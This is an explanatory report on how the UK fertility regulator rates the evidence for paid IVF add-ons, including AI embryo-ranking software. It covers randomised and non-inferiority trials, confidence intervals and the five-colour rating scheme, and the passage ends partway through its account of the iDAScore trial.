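# Evidence grades for AI products sold before randomised trials: lessons from IVF add-ons

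## Background on IVF, its paid extras and randomised trials

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a fertility treatment in which embryologists fertilise eggs in a laboratory and a doctor then places an embryo in the womb. UK clinics also offer optional extras, called add-ons, and often charge for them before a good trial has shown that they lead to more babies. One add-on is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to rank a patient's embryos. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses the clinics, rates the evidence for add-ons by colour.

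Companies that sell chatbots, assistants and other general AI products similarly make claims about what their products can do and how safe they are, often before independent studies have tested those claims. What can a public body honestly tell buyers about a product sold before good trials exist? Would the HFEA's approach suit AI?

### From egg collection to the choice of an embryo

An IVF cycle begins with hormone drugs that make the ovaries ripen many eggs at once. A doctor collects the eggs, and an embryologist either mixes them with sperm or injects one sperm into each egg, which is called intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI). The embryos then grow in an incubator for five or six days, though many stop growing sooner. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia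 and Europe. The median patient had 13 eggs, of which 8 fertilised normally and 4 had become blastocysts (fluid-filled balls of around 150 cells) by day five. These women had better prospects than most, since the trial took only patients under 42 with at least two early blastocysts.

Doctors usually transfer one embryo at a time, because twins and triplets are more often born prematurely and carry more risk for the mother. Single transfers made up 84% of UK embryo transfers in 2024, according to the HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026). The clinic can freeze the other good embryos for later use if the first transfer fails, so someone has to choose which embryo to transfer first.

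Embryologists traditionally choose between embryos by their appearance, or morphology. The embryologist takes the dish out of the incubator, puts it briefly under a microscope and grades each embryo. Care Fertility's *How we select your best embryos with Caremaps-AI®*, a page for patients of a UK clinic group, says that the day-five grade depends on how far the blastocyst has expanded and on the state of the inner cell mass (which forms the baby) and the trophectoderm (which forms the placenta). Experts often disagree about the result. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) cites a study in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one embryo per case in 100 cases, and all ten agreed in only half of the cases.

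In time-lapse imaging, a camera inside the incubator photographs each embryo every few minutes, replacing the embryologist's brief checks. The resulting film shows when the embryo reached two cells, four cells, eight cells and so on, without anyone having to move the dish. Some ranking software uses this film, while other products need only a single still picture.

Care Fertility's product, Caremaps-AI, extracts the timing of each stage of an embryo's development, combines the timings with the embryologist's grade and scores the embryo from 1 to 10. The company puts the chance of a live birth at 7.4% for an embryo that scores 2, 26.2% for a 6 and 45.9% for a 10. These differences do not measure what the software adds, because the score includes the embryologist's grade, and embryos that look poor under the microscope do worse. Some unknown part of the spread therefore reflects information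 the embryologist already had.

iDAScore, the product that Illingworth and colleagues tested, needs no human input of this kind. It is a deep-learning system, which means that it picks up from examples which features of the pictures go with success. It takes in 128 images that cover the period from 12 to 140 hours after insemination, and gives out one number for each embryo. Its developers trained it on 115,832 embryos to predict clinical pregnancy, that is, a pregnancy with a fetal heartbeat on ultrasound. They knew the outcome for only the 14,644 embryos that clinics had transferred.

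Dirican points out that ranking embryos, however well it is done, changes only the order in which a patient receives them. If she goes on to use every one, a better order may bring a baby sooner but cannot raise her total chance of having one. Having a baby sooner is still valuable, especially for patients who would run out of money or patience before using all their embryos.

### What counts as an add-on

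The HFEA's definition has shifted over the years. In 2019, in *The importance of sharing information on treatment add-ons*, it described them as "optional extras, that are being charged for" and that claim to improve the chances of a healthy baby. It adopted a longer definition in July 2022, and the HFEA's *SCAAC meeting papers* (2025) record its decision to cover tests as well as treatments. Under the current wording, in the HFEA's *Treatment add-ons with limited evidence*, it gives information on extras that meet four criteria:

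- licensed UK clinics offer the treatment or test to patients in general, on top of core treatment such as IVF;
- published studies claim that it improves the chance of a baby, or another outcome that the HFEA rates;
- evidence that it works in a clinical setting is lacking or absent;
- patients need unbiased information about its effectiveness and risks.

The definition no longer mentions a charge, so an extra still counts if a clinic includes it in a package price. The third criterion covers only extras whose published studies are not good enough evidence that they work. Embryo-ranking software falls under time-lapse imaging, which the HFEA's *Time-lapse imaging and incubation* rates black, with or without AI, because it has no effect on the chance of having a baby.

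Patients may see the same product presented differently. Care Fertility's *Fee Schedule* (2026) for its Manchester clinic lists Caremaps-AI at £1,075, among options that are "not required" but that the clinic recommends all IVF patients consider. An IVF cycle costs £4,500 before drugs, so Caremaps-AI adds almost a quarter to that price.

### Why patients buy them

Most UK patients pay for their own treatment. The National Health Service (NHS) funded 35% of IVF cycles in 2019 and 28% in 2024. The 2024 share ranged from 54% in Scotland to 25% in England. Private clinics set their own prices, and the same treatment can cost two or three times as much at another clinic, according to the HFEA's *Costs and funding*. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) abandoned a voluntary scheme to help patients compare prices, as the HFEA's *Final update on the CMA's work* explains.

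Advertised prices for an IVF cycle are lower than what patients report paying because they leave out some charges. Queen Mary University of London's *New study reveals significant cost disparities and information gaps* describes a survey of 304 current and prospective patients, whose most recent treatment had cost an average of £11,950 per cycle. The average was £12,977 at private clinics and £6,990 for self-funded patients at NHS facilities. At Care Fertility in Manchester, drugs add between £1,121 and £2,973 to the advertised £4,500, and ICSI adds £1,500 for patients who need it. With drugs, ICSI and AI ranking, the total is between £8,196 and £10,048, before consultations, tests and freezing.

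A single attempt at IVF usually fails. In 2024 the average UK birth rate per embryo transferred was 30%. It was 38% for patients aged 18 to 34 and 8% for those aged 43 to 44. A failed transfer often has no clear explanation, so it can seem plausible that an add-on might have made the difference.

Perrotta and Hamper (2021), in *The crafting of hope*, interviewed 42 patients and partners about how they made these decisions. Many wanted to know that they had tried everything, partly to spare themselves regret later. One woman did not want to "scrimp and waste £5,000", the price of a cycle, by leaving out a £500 endometrial scratch (scratching the lining of the womb). Another knew what a randomised trial was but said she had abandoned her scientific standards. Perrotta and Hamper do not think this irrational, given how much these people wanted a child. However, their sample included nobody who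 had ended treatment without a pregnancy or a baby, the group most likely to judge the extras more critically in hindsight.

A Care Fertility cycle with mid-range drugs costs about £6,500 and, at the national average, gives a 30% chance of a birth from the first transfer. That is roughly £220 per percentage point, so embryo ranking at £1,075 would need to raise the chance by about five points to be as good a use of the money. The HFEA similarly advises people who pay for their own treatment that they may want to consider several cycles of plain IVF before spending large sums on unproven extras in one cycle.

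No patient can tell from her own case whether an extra raised her chance of having a baby by five percentage points, because she sees only one result and never learns what would have happened without the extra. Even if the extra does nothing, about three in ten buyers will have a baby from the transfer and may well credit the extra.

Clinics often recommend the extras that patients use. In the HFEA's *National Patient Survey 2024* (2025), 73% of 1,500 patients had used at least one additional test, treatment or technology, a category that includes supplements and acupuncture as well as the listed add-ons. The share was 76% among private patients and 57% among NHS patients. Of those who used one, 59% did so on the clinic's recommendation, while 30% had asked for it themselves.

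The Netherlands shows how much the sale of add-ons depends on who pays for treatment. According to *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026), Dutch basic insurance covers the first three IVF cycles, insured care must be proven effective, and clinics may not charge patients for unproven add-ons. Most Dutch clinics are cautious about AI embryo ranking, and Dutch success rates are no lower than British ones. Two countries are weak evidence for a general rule, but Dutch patients presumably hope for a baby as much as British patients do, so hope alone cannot explain the British market for add-ons.

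### What a randomised trial can show

Single patients cannot judge an add-on, and comparing many patients who bought it with many who did not can make a useless add-on look effective. In an invented example, a clinic treats 400 people: 240 younger patients, each with a 40% chance of a birth, and 160 older patients, each with a 10% chance. It sells embryo-ranking software that has no effect on births. Younger patients tend to have more embryos to rank, so they are more likely to buy it.

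| Group | Younger | Older | Births | Birth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who bought ranking | 160 | 40 | 68 | 34% |
| Patients who did not | 80 | 120 | 44 | 22% |
| Ranking, assigned by lot | 120 | 80 | 56 | 28% |
| Grading by eye, assigned by lot | 120 | 80 | 56 | 28% |

In the first two rows, a worthless product appears to add 12 percentage points. The last two rows show the same 400 people in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the software, and the advantage disappears. (A real draw would rarely split the ages so evenly, but on average it would favour neither group.) An analyst could also remove the error by comparing younger people with younger people and older with older, because clinics record age. Analysts can't make this adjustment for differences that clinics don't record, but randomisation balances those too, on average.

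Before-and-after comparisons are also unreliable. The UK birth rate per embryo transferred rose from 20% in 2014 to 30% in 2024, so a clinic that bought almost any new device in 2014 could now show a large improvement, even if the device had no effect.

A large sample does not solve this problem either. Care Fertility cites its own 2017 study of more than 23,000 cycles, which reported a "highly significant" increase in births among patients under 38 when clinics used its ranking tool. King's Global Affairs describes the evidence behind one clinic group's in-house tool as retrospective, meaning that researchers looked back at treatments that had already happened. That tool was priced at £995, the price Care Fertility used to quote for Caremaps-AI. With 23,000 cycles, chance is unlikely to explain a difference in births, but differences between the patients might.

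Almost all tests of the software's accuracy have a related weakness, which is that they are retrospective. They can use only embryos that somebody chose to transfer, so they cannot show what would have happened to an embryo that the software preferred and the embryologist passed over. Bonhomme (2026), in *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?*, cites a review in which AI models predicted pregnancy with 81.5% accuracy, against 51% for embryologists. *Towards Automation in IVF* reports a more modest result for iDAScore, an area under the curve of 0.66 for live birth, which is about the same as embryologists achieve. This means that, given one embryo that led to a birth and one that did not, the software would score the first higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Researchers have to let the software choose embryos to find out how its preferred ones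 would turn out, and when Illingworth and colleagues did so, it showed no advantage in pregnancies.

A randomised trial still leaves uncertainty, which researchers express as a 95% confidence interval. For the difference between two birth rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ patients, the usual approximation is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

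If researchers repeated the same trial many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. In the invented trial, with 200 patients in each group, the interval runs from about −9 to +9 percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with a product that has no effect, one that adds the five points that would make it worth paying for, or one that takes five points away. Finding no difference in a trial of this size doesn't show that the product has no effect. With 2,000 patients in each group, the interval would shrink to about 3 points either side of the measured difference.

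The interval accounts only for chance. For the patients who chose for themselves, the formula gives a gain of between 3 and 21 points. That range excludes zero, so a seller could truthfully call the result statistically significant even though the product is worthless.

Patients want a baby, but many trials count clinical pregnancies, which are known within weeks. Clinical pregnancy is then a surrogate outcome, an easier measurement that stands in for the one people care about. The two are fairly close, as Illingworth and colleagues recorded 505 clinical pregnancies and 444 live births, but pregnancy losses can differ between groups. The software group had 248 pregnancies and 212 births, and the group with grading by eye had 257 and 232, so a gap of 9 pregnancies became a gap of 20 births. Chance could easily account for that widening. Illingworth and colleagues chose clinical pregnancy as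 their main outcome because the developers had trained iDAScore to predict it. That makes it a fair test of the software, although it doesn't show whether the patient goes on to have a baby.

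## How the UK fertility regulator grades the evidence for add-ons

Few patients can interpret a confidence interval, so the HFEA uses colours to rate the evidence for each add-on. Its Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee (SCAAC), made up of HFEA board members and outside experts, decides each rating.

### From three colours to five

SCAAC settled on a traffic-light scheme in 2017, and the HFEA dates its public launch to 2019. The minutes of an October 2019 meeting, published by the HFEA (2019), give the criteria:

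- green required more than one high-quality randomised trial in the add-on's favour;
- amber meant a small or conflicting body of evidence, so that SCAAC wanted more research and could not recommend routine use;
- red meant that no evidence showed the add-on to be effective and safe.

The Progress Educational Trust, a UK charity, says this scheme used only randomised trials and covered only whether an add-on led to more live births.

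The main problem was that an add-on could be rated red because nobody had run a good trial, because good trials had found no difference, or because they had pointed to harm. Lensen, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 73 people about the scheme and found that red mixed "no evidence" with evidence of harm, which patients would want to tell apart. In 2019, one SCAAC member worried that patients would take amber for the safe choice, because no add-on on the list was green. Another pointed out that further research might well turn an amber add-on red. Grading add-ons only on births also caused difficulty. Freezing all the embryos and transferring one in a later cycle was rated amber, although doctors knew that it prevented ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome (OHSS), a dangerous over-reaction to the hormone drugs.

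The HFEA's board approved a five-colour rating system in July 2022, and its advisory committee, SCAAC, first used it in July 2023. The HFEA announced the new ratings to patients that October in *UK fertility regulator launches improved ratings for fertility treatment ‘add-ons’*. Each colour has a symbol, which The Independent described.

| Colour and symbol | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Green, plus sign | On balance, high-quality evidence shows that the add-on improves the outcome |
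| Yellow, plus-minus sign | Moderate- or high-quality studies conflict, so it is unclear whether the add-on improves the outcome |
| Grey, question mark | Too little moderate- or high-quality evidence exists to rate effectiveness |
| Black, zero | On balance, moderate- or high-quality evidence shows no effect on the outcome |
| Red, exclamation mark | There are potential safety concerns, or moderate- or high-quality evidence suggests on balance that the add-on may make treatment less effective, or both |

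Each colour rating now applies to one add-on, one outcome and one group of patients, so an add-on can have several ratings. Green also requires stronger evidence than the other colours, since moderate-quality evidence is enough for black but not for green.

Grey and black ratings are easy to confuse because patients have no good reason to expect a benefit from either kind of add-on. Researchers have properly tested black-rated add-ons and found no effect, whereas a good trial of a grey-rated one could still come out either way.

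In July 2023, SCAAC gave three different ratings to four add-ons that had all been red in 2019, according to HFEA minutes. It moved two to grey: assisted hatching, in which an embryologist opens or thins the embryo's shell, and IMSI (selecting sperm under very high magnification). It moved PICSI (selecting sperm that bind to hyaluronic acid) to black because a large trial had ruled out any major effect on births. SCAAC kept genetic screening of embryos at red because the screening may lower the chance of a baby.

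The new red rating can still mean either that SCAAC is concerned about a patient's health or that it thinks the add-on lowers her chance of having a baby. She has to read the text underneath to find out which.

### How SCAAC reaches a rating

Doctors, academics and patient organisations can apply to have an add-on rated if a UK clinic offers it and claims, without conclusive evidence, that it improves results, or if they fear that it does harm. For example, a SCAAC member agreed in February 2025 to prepare the application for platelet-rich plasma (PRP), which is made from the patient's own blood. The committee accepted in June that PRP met the criteria and rated it in October. The HFEA planned to put the text for patients online in February 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *Prioritisation of horizon scanning topics and committee workplan 2026/27*). The process was due to take about a year in total, and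 clinics could go on selling the treatment during that time.

A review panel next decides which patients and outcomes to consider, and HFEA staff search for studies. The rating paper on sperm DNA tests, published alongside Mincheva (2026), in *Emerging technologies in embryo and gamete testing*, describes a typical search. Staff searched Medline and two trial registries for studies from the previous ten years, leaving out conference abstracts and papers not yet peer reviewed. They found 18 randomised trials, but most tested slightly different treatments. Nine involved antioxidants or other supplements, for example, and hardly any two used the same mixture. Staff therefore widened the search and added 14 non-randomised studies.

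An outside statistician then assesses the studies using GRADE, a method that many medical guideline writers share. GRADE sorts the evidence on each outcome into four levels of certainty:

- high: the true effect is very likely close to the estimate;
- moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different;
- low: the true effect may well be substantially different;
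- very low: the estimate is little better than a guess.

Evidence from randomised trials normally starts with a grade of high, and evidence from observational studies with a grade of low. Reviewers then lower the grade for any of five weaknesses, and the HFEA's reviews contain examples of four. One is risk of bias, which affected most trials of testosterone. Another is inconsistency, as when four decent studies of freezing all embryos gave conflicting results on births. Indirectness means that a study doesn't match the question, like a trial of assisted hatching in which doctors transferred two or three embryos at once, which UK clinics now seldom do. Imprecision means a wide confidence interval, as in three trials of intravenous immunoglobulin (IVIG), an infusion of antibodies from donated blood. The remaining weakness is publication bias, where researchers don't publish disappointing results.

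GRADE measures how far to trust an estimate, and the colour also reflects the direction of the effect. If certainty is low, the add-on is rated grey, whatever the studies seem to show. If certainty is moderate or high, the colour depends on whether the add-on helped, had no effect or made outcomes worse. A safety concern makes the rating red regardless of the certainty or the effect.

The statistician recommends a rating but judges only the methods of the studies, and SCAAC makes the decision. Its minutes record agreement rather than votes. The committee sometimes departs from the statistician's advice, as it did over hyaluronate-enriched medium (sold as EmbryoGlue), a fluid in which the clinic bathes the embryo just before transfer. In July 2023 the statistician, Andy Vail of the University of Manchester, counted at least three good studies with broadly consistent results in its favour.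 SCAAC removed one of them because it had tested a different kind of fluid, decided that nothing important had appeared since the last review, and left the rating at amber, the minutes' word for yellow. But a yellow rating now requires conflicting studies, and the minutes mention no conflict. The committee seems to have carried over the old rating although the definition had changed.

According to Taylor, SCAAC must repeat the full review every five years, so the next is due by July 2028. Members can raise new studies at any meeting between reviews.

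### Tests, statisticians and money

The scheme covered only treatments until July 2025, when the HFEA's board extended it to tests. SCAAC had asked to rate two that clinics were selling: microbiome tests, which examine the bacteria in the reproductive tract, and sperm DNA fragmentation tests, which check for breaks in the DNA of sperm. SCAAC rates a test on whether patients do better when doctors act on the result, not on how accurately it measures something. A perfectly accurate test could therefore get a grey or black rating if it leads to no treatment that helps. This seems the right criterion for somebody deciding whether to pay for a test.

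The extension also meant more work. Vail had done the statistical reviews for SCAAC in 2019, 2023 and early 2025. By October 2025, according to the minutes in the HFEA's *Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee (SCAAC)* (2025), staff were looking for three to five biostatisticians with experience of GRADE. Two new statisticians, Zipporah Iheozor-Ejiofor and Arun Kumar, presented the reviews of tests in June 2026. A larger pool makes the scheme less dependent on one person, although two reviewers may disagree about whether evidence is of moderate or low certainty.

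The clinics that offer the add-ons SCAAC rates also help to fund the HFEA, whose income comes from licence fees, fees for IVF treatments and a government grant. The HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2025) papers forecast a £425,000 deficit for the year, largely because clinics had been less active than budgeted. The regulator therefore has a financial interest in the number of treatments, but not obviously in the number of add-ons. If anything, its advice to put plain IVF cycles before add-ons would bring in more fees.

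Individual members have closer commercial ties. Alison Campbell, who advises SCAAC, is the chief scientific officer of Care Fertility, which sells the Caremaps-AI ranking software. Campbell attended the July 2023 meeting that rated time-lapse imaging black. At the October 2025 meeting, Campbell declared that Care Fertility's Spanish clinics offer PRP, and the committee rated PRP red. Both ratings went against Care Fertility's commercial interest, although two decisions prove little.

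### The ratings in late 2026

The table gives the latest decision on each add-on. The middle column is about the chance of having a baby.

| Add-on | Chance of a baby | Ratings for other outcomes or groups | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lapse imaging | Black | Separate black ratings for automated and manual analysis | July 2023 |
| PICSI | Black, for male-factor infertility | Grey for miscarriage in older women | July 2023 |
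| Genetic screening of embryos (PGT-A) | Red | Green for miscarriage; grey for both outcomes in older women | July 2023 |
| Endometrial receptivity testing (timing the transfer by a test of the womb lining) | Red | None | July 2023 |
| IVIG | Red | Red for miscarriage | July 2023 |
| Steroids | Red | Red for miscarriage | July 2023 |
| Platelet-rich plasma | Red, for five patient groups | Not rated for most patients | October 2025 |
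| Endometrial scratching | Yellow | Grey after repeated failed implantation | July 2023 |
| Freezing all embryos | Yellow | Green for preventing OHSS | July 2023 |
| Hyaluronate-enriched medium | Yellow | None | July 2023 |
| Assisted hatching | Grey | None | July 2023 |
| IMSI | Grey | Grey for male-factor infertility | July 2023 |
| Intralipids (a fat infusion meant to calm the immune system) | Grey | Grey for miscarriage | July 2023 |
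| Intrauterine culture (keeping the early embryo in a device in the womb) | Grey | None | July 2023 |
| Androgen supplements | Grey | Black for one hormone, DHEA, in women with few eggs | February 2025 |
| Microbiome testing | Grey | Grey after repeated failed implantation and for an inflamed womb lining | June 2026 |
| Sperm DNA fragmentation testing | Grey | Red if it leads to surgical sperm retrieval | June 2026 |

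No add-on is green for the chance of a baby, as the patient charity Fertility Network UK noted when the new colours came out. This is partly because the HFEA lists an add-on only if evidence of its effectiveness is lacking. Some SCAAC members argued in 2019 that any add-on rated green should become standard practice and leave the list. The absence of green therefore doesn't show that nothing new in IVF works.

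The summary list on the HFEA's website gives each add-on one colour and describes it as applying to most fertility patients. This is misleading for some entries. PRP is listed as red, although SCAAC declined to rate it for most patients because it saw no good medical reason to offer them PRP. Sperm DNA testing is listed as grey, but one of the operations it can lead to is rated red.

### A screening test that is both red and green

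Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A) is the hardest add-on to sum up in a single verdict. An embryologist removes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory counts their chromosomes. The clinic then avoids transferring embryos with missing or extra chromosomes, because these seldom develop into a baby and often miscarry.

For most patients, SCAAC rated it red for improving the chance of a baby and green for reducing miscarriages. An invented example shows how both ratings can be right. Of 100 embryos, 60 are normal and 40 are abnormal. Half of the normal embryos would lead to a birth and a tenth to a miscarriage. None of the abnormal ones would lead to a birth, and a fifth would lead to a miscarriage. The test finds all 40 abnormal embryos but also wrongly rejects 6 normal ones.

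| If patients use every embryo they have | Transfers | Births | Miscarriages | Births per transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the test | 100 | 30 | 14 | 30% |
| With the test | 54 | 27 | 5 | 50% |

A clinic could truthfully advertise far more births per transfer and far fewer miscarriages even though three fewer babies were born. PGT-A does wrongly reject some embryos. A biopsy may pick up only abnormal cells from an embryo that also contains normal ones, and such mixed embryos have led to healthy births. In July 2023 Vail described an important trial with a similar pattern. Patients who had PGT-A did better at the first transfer, but they had fewer births in total and waited longer for them.

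The HFEA explains beside the green rating that fewer miscarriages may not mean more babies, and SCAAC's members agreed that a green rating is not encouragement to have the test. But a clinic could still quote the green rating without the red one. The committee could have avoided that by rating births alone, as the old scheme did, but that would have hidden a real benefit from patients who dread another miscarriage more than a longer wait.

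The evidence for PGT-A's green rating is also open to question. The HFEA cautions that in some groups, particularly older women, miscarriage was only a secondary outcome of the trials, which makes the result less reliable. SCAAC rated PICSI grey for miscarriage in older women for that reason. It had several consistent studies for PGT-A and only one trial for PICSI, which may justify the different ratings.

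PGT-A was still rated red for births in June 2026. At that month's meeting, recorded in the HFEA's *Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee (SCAAC)* (2026), members discussed a study of UK treatment records from 2012 to 2018 that linked PGT-A with fewer live births. The study was observational and included few women over 40, the group most likely to have abnormal embryos, so it does little to resolve the grey ratings for older women.

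### Platelet-rich plasma and the second meaning of red

To make PRP, a clinic spins a sample of the patient's blood to concentrate the platelets, which release substances that help cells grow. A doctor then injects it into the ovaries to try to produce more eggs, or puts it into the womb to try to improve the lining. The HFEA's *Platelet-rich plasma (PRP)* lists 35 studies that SCAAC considered. Only one of the studies on injection into the ovaries was of moderate or high quality, and that small study found no improvement in births.

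On effectiveness alone, this add-on would be rated grey. SCAAC rated it red because of safety concerns, although nobody had shown that it harmed patients. Almost none of the studies examined safety, and the six that did assessed only how well patients tolerated the procedure. The committee worried that no standard exists for preparing the plasma or training staff, that injections can cause infection and bleeding, and that nobody knows what the plasma does to eggs or embryos.

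It is reasonable to warn patients about an invasive procedure with no proven benefit, even before anyone has counted the injuries. But SCAAC has to judge how much concern justifies a red, and its threshold is not obvious. In June 2026 some members wanted microbiome testing to be red, because it leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics that may not be needed, which encourages resistant bacteria. The committee chose grey and described the risk in the accompanying text. At the same meeting it gave a red to surgical sperm retrieval after a DNA test, citing the invasiveness of the operation and the lack of benefit. Separate marks for safety and effectiveness, which a member suggested for the patient text in 2019, would remove the ambiguity.

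### Time-lapse imaging and AI

In July 2023 Vail told SCAAC that five moderate- or high-quality studies of time-lapse imaging had consistently found no improvement in live births, whether a person or a program analysed the pictures. One member said their clinic had internal data showing a benefit, but the clinic had not published a trial. SCAAC gave time-lapse imaging two black ratings, one for analysis by an embryologist and one for automated analysis, which the HFEA defines as the use of algorithms or artificial intelligence.

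The rating for AI has a weaker basis than the rating for time-lapse as a whole. The studies that Vail reviewed are from 2012 to 2022. Two larger trials followed in 2024, including the test of iDAScore by Illingworth and colleagues. SCAAC discussed both that October, and the HFEA added them to its list of studies, noting that the independent statistician had not reviewed them. So the HFEA has applied a rating based on older programs to newer ones without putting the main trial of a newer one through its full procedure. Doing so would probably not have changed the rating, since that trial found no advantage in pregnancies. A manufacturer could still fairly complain that the HFEA had skipped a step, which would be easy to correct now that the HFEA is recruiting more statisticians.

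The rating also has gaps. It covers automated analysis in a time-lapse incubator, so software that ranks embryos from a single still picture has no rating. SCAAC looked only at fresh transfers, not at frozen embryos that patients use later. The black rating applies only to the chance of having a baby. The HFEA accepts that time-lapse incubators are a convenient way to grow embryos, so the rating doesn't contradict a clinic's decision to buy one to save staff time.

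### When black is too strong

Black is the most useful rating for a patient who wants to save money, so it is tempting to assign it too early. In February 2025 SCAAC considered DHEA, a hormone supplement that some clinics suggest to women with few eggs. According to the HFEA's minutes, three trials had a low risk of bias and found no increase in eggs collected, but together they included fewer than 1,000 women. Vail said that a sizeable effect was still possible, that a proper answer would need at least 3,000 participants, and that either black or yellow was defensible.

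If 15% of such women have a baby, a trial of 1,000 women in two equal groups would give a 95% confidence interval of about 4.4 percentage points either side of the estimated difference in birth rates. With 3,000 women, the margin would be about 2.6 points. An improvement from 15% to 19% would matter a great deal to these patients, but trials of this size could easily miss it.

SCAAC chose a black rating for both eggs and births. One argument was that patients would find "a conclusive answer" useful, and the chair supported adding a caveat that the trials did not exclude a small benefit. But the trials had not provided a conclusive answer. Grey would have fitted the published definitions better, because there was too little evidence to tell whether there was a benefit.

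SCAAC considered the supplement testosterone at the same meeting, and its rating shows that the choice of studies can matter as much as the criteria. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had concluded that testosterone "likely improves live birth and clinical pregnancy rates" in women who respond poorly to the drugs, but SCAAC rated it grey. Nearly half of Cochrane's favourable evidence came from three trials published between 2006 and 2011, which the HFEA's ten-year limit excluded. Vail partly defended the limit, noting that early studies tend to find large effects that later ones do not repeat. But a trial's age is a poor guide to its quality, and a reviewer could have judged the three trials on their methods instead.

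### How other assessors judge the same add-ons

The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE), the main professional society in the field, issued recommendations on add-ons in 2023. SCAAC saw a draft that July. Both agreed that time-lapse imaging, with or without selection software, had not been shown to produce more births. ESHRE also advised against PICSI, receptivity tests and the routine use of PGT-A, in line with SCAAC's black and red ratings.

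ESHRE and SCAAC disagreed about other add-ons. ESHRE recommended hyaluronate-enriched medium when a doctor transfers a single embryo, while SCAAC rated it yellow. ESHRE rejected intralipids because they had no rationale, caused side effects and brought no clinical benefit, while SCAAC rated them grey. Most of the difference arises because ESHRE advises doctors what to do, while SCAAC describes the state of the evidence. Advising against an infusion that nobody has shown to work is sensible, but a hopeful patient may read grey as "it might work".

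Professional bodies disagree about sperm DNA testing. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, tells doctors in its updated fertility guideline not to do the test, and not to offer supplements or surgical sperm retrieval on the basis of its results. NICE's committee reasoned that no treatment for sperm DNA damage had shown a convincing benefit, and that there was no agreed test or threshold. ESHRE doesn't recommend the test either. But in 2025 the European Association of Urology strongly recommended it for couples with repeated miscarriages and for men with unexplained infertility.

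SCAAC's grey ratings fall between these positions. They don't tell a patient what to do, but they correctly show that the studies do not settle the matter, which she would not learn from reading only one of the guidelines. NICE's *Pre-implantation genetic testing for aneuploidy as a treatment add-on* (2026) assesses cost-effectiveness as well as clinical benefit. SCAAC's colours leave out cost, so a £50 supplement and a £5,000 procedure with equal evidence would get the same colour.

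### The missing size of the effect

A colour rating also doesn't show how large a benefit or loss is. The HFEA acknowledges this on every add-on's page and tells patients to discuss it with their clinic, which also sells the add-on.

Endometrial scratching shows how much the omission can matter. In 2023 Vail reported a benefit of 1–2%, presumably percentage points, that narrowly missed statistical significance. A newer analysis of pooled individual patient records estimated an odds ratio of 1.25, which would raise the UK average birth rate per embryo transferred from 30% to about 35%. If IVF costs roughly £220 per percentage point, as estimated earlier, a £500 scratch has to add about 2.3 points to be worth buying. Leaving aside the pain of the procedure, it is poor value on Vail's figure and good value on the newer one, but the patient sees a yellow rating in either case.

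The objection is weaker for grey add-ons, where any effect size would come from studies that SCAAC does not trust. Leaving the figure out protects patients, because a clinic could otherwise print "raises your chance by 12 points" in its brochure and cite the regulator, and patients would remember the number longer than the warning about it.

The HFEA could keep its green, yellow and black ratings and make them more informative. It already pays for a statistical review, and it could publish the confidence interval next to each rating in plain words, such as "out of 100 patients, between 2 fewer and 4 more would have a baby". The intervals would also show which black ratings rest on large trials and which, like the one for DHEA, don't rule out a worthwhile benefit.

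## Non-inferiority trials and the randomised tests of embryo ranking

In the largest randomised trial of AI embryo ranking, 46.5% of women became pregnant when the iDAScore software chose the embryo and 48.2% when an embryologist did. The software's maker and its critics have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures, mostly because the researchers set out to show only that the software was not much worse than an embryologist, not that it was better.

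### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

A new treatment usually has to work better than the old one, but doctors may want to adopt a method that works no better if it is cheaper, faster or easier on the patient, as long as patients lose little or nothing. Researchers test such methods in non-inferiority trials. Before the trial they set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they will tolerate, and afterwards they check whether the data rule out a bigger loss. They need a margin because no trial can show that two methods are exactly equal.

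Let the difference be the new method's success rate minus the standard method's, and let *m* be the margin. The conclusion depends on where the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies:

- superiority: the whole interval is above zero;
- non-inferiority: the whole interval is above −*m*;
- equivalence: the whole interval is between −*m* and +*m*;
- inferiority: the whole interval is below zero.

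The intervals in this table are invented, and the margin is 5 percentage points.

| 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +1 to +9 | Superior, and so also non-inferior |
| −3 to +7 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be superior |
| −3 to +3 | Equivalent, and so also non-inferior |
| −4 to −1 | Equivalent within the margin, but slightly worse |
| −8 to +4 | Inconclusive |
| −12 to −2 | Inferior, perhaps by less than the margin |

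A trial that fails to show non-inferiority has not necessarily shown inferiority. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −8 to +4 shows neither, because it includes both losses of more than 5 points and gains. The usual remedy is a bigger trial.

Whether non-inferiority is worth proving depends on who benefits from the new method. Software that saves an embryologist's time could suit a clinic even if it produces no extra babies. A patient who pays extra for the software gains nothing from the time saved, so she needs evidence of superiority. She might also object to the margin, which allowed a loss of up to 5 pregnancies per 100 women. The researchers expected about 35 in 100 women to become pregnant with the standard method, so a loss of 5 would be one pregnancy in seven, although some of these women would later conceive from another embryo.

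### The iDAScore trial

Vitrolife, which makes iDAScore and the EmbryoScope incubators it works with, paid for the trial. Its employees helped design the study and write the paper, while independent organisations collected and analysed the data. Illingworth and colleagues finished recruiting 1,066 patients in September 2022. They excluded women who planned genetic testing of their embryos or used donated eggs.

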